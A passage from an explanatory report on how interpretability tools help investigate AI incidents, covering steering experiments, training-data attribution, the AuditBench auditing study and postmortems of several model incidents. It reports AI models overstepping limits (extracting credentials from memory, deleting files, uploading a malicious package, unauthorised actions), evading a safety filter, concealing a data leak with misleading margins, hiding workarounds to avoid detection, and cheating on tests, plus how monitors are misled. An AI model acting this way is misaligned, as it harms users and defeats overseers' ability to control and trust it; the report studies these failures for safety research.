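Anthropic checked its interpretation by having the model continue the transcript as the user, or as the author of a document analysing the transcript. One simulated user said that the search results were fake and meant to test the model. In 12 of 30 analyses, the model mentioned that the answer could be considered uncooperative or deceptive. These continuations support the injection theory, but the model wrote them after the event, which is also the weakness of the PocketOS agent's confession.

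### Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview and used steering to test internal causes. It studied earlier versions of the model, which behaved worse than the released one. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials more and more aggressively and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory.

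Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the search and grew stronger as it escalated. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method were also active, which fits Anthropic's tentative explanation that the model was overeager to finish the task. Another possible explanation is that the model took the user's reply as a sign that it was allowed to have the credentials. Anthropic acknowledges that the internal evidence shows awareness of risk but doesn't clearly show that the model knew its actions were wrong.

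The model searched for credentials less often both when Anthropic suppressed the "unsafe and risky code" feature and when Anthropic moderately strengthened it. With the feature suppressed, the model tried to finish the task by ordinary means, whereas with it strengthened, the model refused and called the task unsafe. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the idea of the risky action and a negative judgment of it. An investigator who tested only one direction would conclude that the feature either drove the search or restrained the model, and would miss the other effect. Investigators therefore need to steer in both directions and at several strengths.

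In a larger experiment, Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete. It cut off real transcripts just before the damage and let the model continue them many times. Patterns linked to caution and careful analysis made the model think more before acting and do less damage. Patterns linked to feeling peaceful or relaxed made it think less and do more damage, while those linked to frustration and paranoia made it more careful. The peaceful patterns had also been more active before real destructive actions than before harmless steps, and the careful ones less active.

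These results make carelessness a more likely explanation than a deliberate decision to do damage. If the model had already weighed the harm and accepted it, making it think longer should have helped much less. They also suggest that making an agent reason before any command it can't undo could prevent some of this damage. The transcripts alone could show that the model hadn't reasoned much, but not that the lack of reasoning contributed to the damage.

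The tools sometimes gave different impressions of the same action. In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a program. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy were active. But an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words, produced the phrase "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic concluded that the model was tracking that it was getting round a check, but did not regard this as wrong. If so, the workaround was closer to a mistake than to misalignment.

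In its later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model is aware, when it occasionally acts recklessly, that its actions are "transgressive". This leaves the same question open, since it could mean that the model knows its users would object, or only that it registers breaking a rule.

The internal evidence was most informative in a case that involved both a mistake and misconduct. The model was forbidden to read the database records that held the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened its stated margin of error to make the figure look "tight but not implausibly tight".

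Anyone reading the transcript could see the concealment in the model's written reasoning, and might also have suspected that the broad search was a deliberate trick. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and holding privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model therefore probably found the answer by accident, though an inactive feature is weaker evidence than an active one, because the autoencoder may have no feature for the relevant thought.

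In another case, the model built a workaround for its file permissions that deleted itself after use. It added a comment saying the deletion would keep later file comparisons tidy, which was technically plausible. The verbalizer described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for concealment and manipulation were active. This internal evidence casts doubt on an excuse that investigators couldn't have ruled out from the transcript alone. Anthropic reports no steering tests for either cover-up, and it has not seen this behaviour in the released version.

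### Tracing behaviour back to training

A correct account of what the model was tracking does not explain why it learned to act that way. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) reports early progress on this question. OpenAI researchers trained models further on deliberately bad data, such as insecure code or incorrect advice, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers found a "toxic persona" feature, linked to morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the badly trained models reduced them. However, the researchers had chosen the bad data themselves, while investigators of an incident start with the behaviour and have to find the data that led to it.

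Anthropic tried to do this for Mythos Preview. It cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and had two versions of the model continue them, one from before the later stages of training and one from after. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased most, while destructive actions and deception had decreased modestly. The researchers could not tie these changes to particular features, partly because the same feature could have different effects at different stages of training. They had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour, and in some cases found examples that had rewarded it.

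Monitoring features during training can also expose a faulty task before it does harm. In one task, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active as the model planned this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it regarded as binding.

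The interpretability company Goodfire has tested a more systematic method by retraining a model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. In one stage of training, the model learned from pairs of answers, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Afterwards, it complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

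The researchers calculated how the activations differed between a compliant answer and a refusal, and averaged this difference over 150 prompts to get a vector *b*. For each training pair *i*, they calculated the difference *dᵢ* between the preferred and rejected answers. They then ranked the pairs by similarity:

scoreᵢ = (*b* · *dᵢ*) / (|*b*| |*dᵢ*|)

A score near 1 means the pair pushed the model in the same direction as the harmful behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so many of the labels seemed reversed.

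| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers | 84% |

Retraining is the strongest test of cause in this section because it repeats the training without the suspected cause. It shows that these pairs caused much of the behaviour. The 37% that remained after the first change could come from examples the method missed or from something else in training. Swapping labels also slightly reduced the model's mathematics score.

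Goodfire calculates that ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $500 using a language model as judge, but this doesn't include retraining. Retraining is affordable for a small model but could be very expensive for one the size of those behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had also learned partly by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, so there would be no ready-made set of preferred and rejected answers to rank.

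### Where internal tools help an automated investigator

Researchers can measure how well these tools work by hiding a known behaviour in a model and asking an investigator to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, through demonstrations or through invented documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

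The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, made ten guesses, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model.

| What the investigator could use | Access to activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | No | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a batch of varied texts for the model to complete | No | 58.0% |
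| Conversation, plus a batch of chats in which the model writes the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a batch of answers whose opening words are already written | No | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to activations. On the models that were easiest to investigate, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. This is discouraging because investigators are most likely to need internal evidence when a model hides its behaviour well.

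Steering models towards honesty failed because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

Autoencoders helped little overall but a lot in one case. With models trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through ordinary conversation, in 8 when features about regulation and criticism of government guided its questions, and in 15 when it used batches of text for the models to complete. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce the right clue without helping the investigator reach the answer. The investigator was Haiku 4.5,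 and a more capable model might do better.

AuditBench also differs from an incident investigation. Its internal tools mostly examined activations on 50 general questions, where a hidden behaviour might never appear. After an incident, investigators know which action did the damage and can look at the activations just before it. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to find an unknown behaviour than of how hard it is to explain a known one.

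Simpler tools may widen access to these methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use a model's individual neurons instead of an autoencoder, which avoids extra training. Steering open models through their neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained tools, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, they were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

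### Internal evidence in real incidents

Anthropic has used internal evidence in a public postmortem, but only as supporting evidence. In one of the four incidents that METR is investigating, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

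Behavioural experiments did the most to change Anthropic's view. Stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly affected the attack until that evidence became unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each result without the earlier context, were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. Anthropic's analysis of activations only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state showed. Anthropic would probably have diagnosed biased reasoning without this internal evidence. The company also found no single root cause in training. Examples of biased reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as those runs went on.

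In a second incident, the same model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The institute's own researchers relied on simulated copies of the test and on questions to the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. This is strong evidence against a simple mistake, and getting it required no access to the model's activations.

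As of early December 2026, no public postmortem of a real incident seems to have relied mainly on evidence from inside the model. The need for such evidence is growing, however. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its transcripts may reveal less. Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the PyPI incident, those that read the model's reasoning missed the attack because the reasoning led them to conclude that the systems were simulated.

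Tools that translate activations into text could provide a separate check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer, which describes activations in text, together with a second model that is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description that loses important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions. It doesn't directly reward them for being true, and Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details. Anthropic puts more trust in a concept that recurs across several words of the transcript.

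Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such a tool for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database. So with the full transcript, Anthropic could look for signs that the agent believed the volume was a test copy, then use steering to test whether that belief affected the deletion. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its deployed models, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
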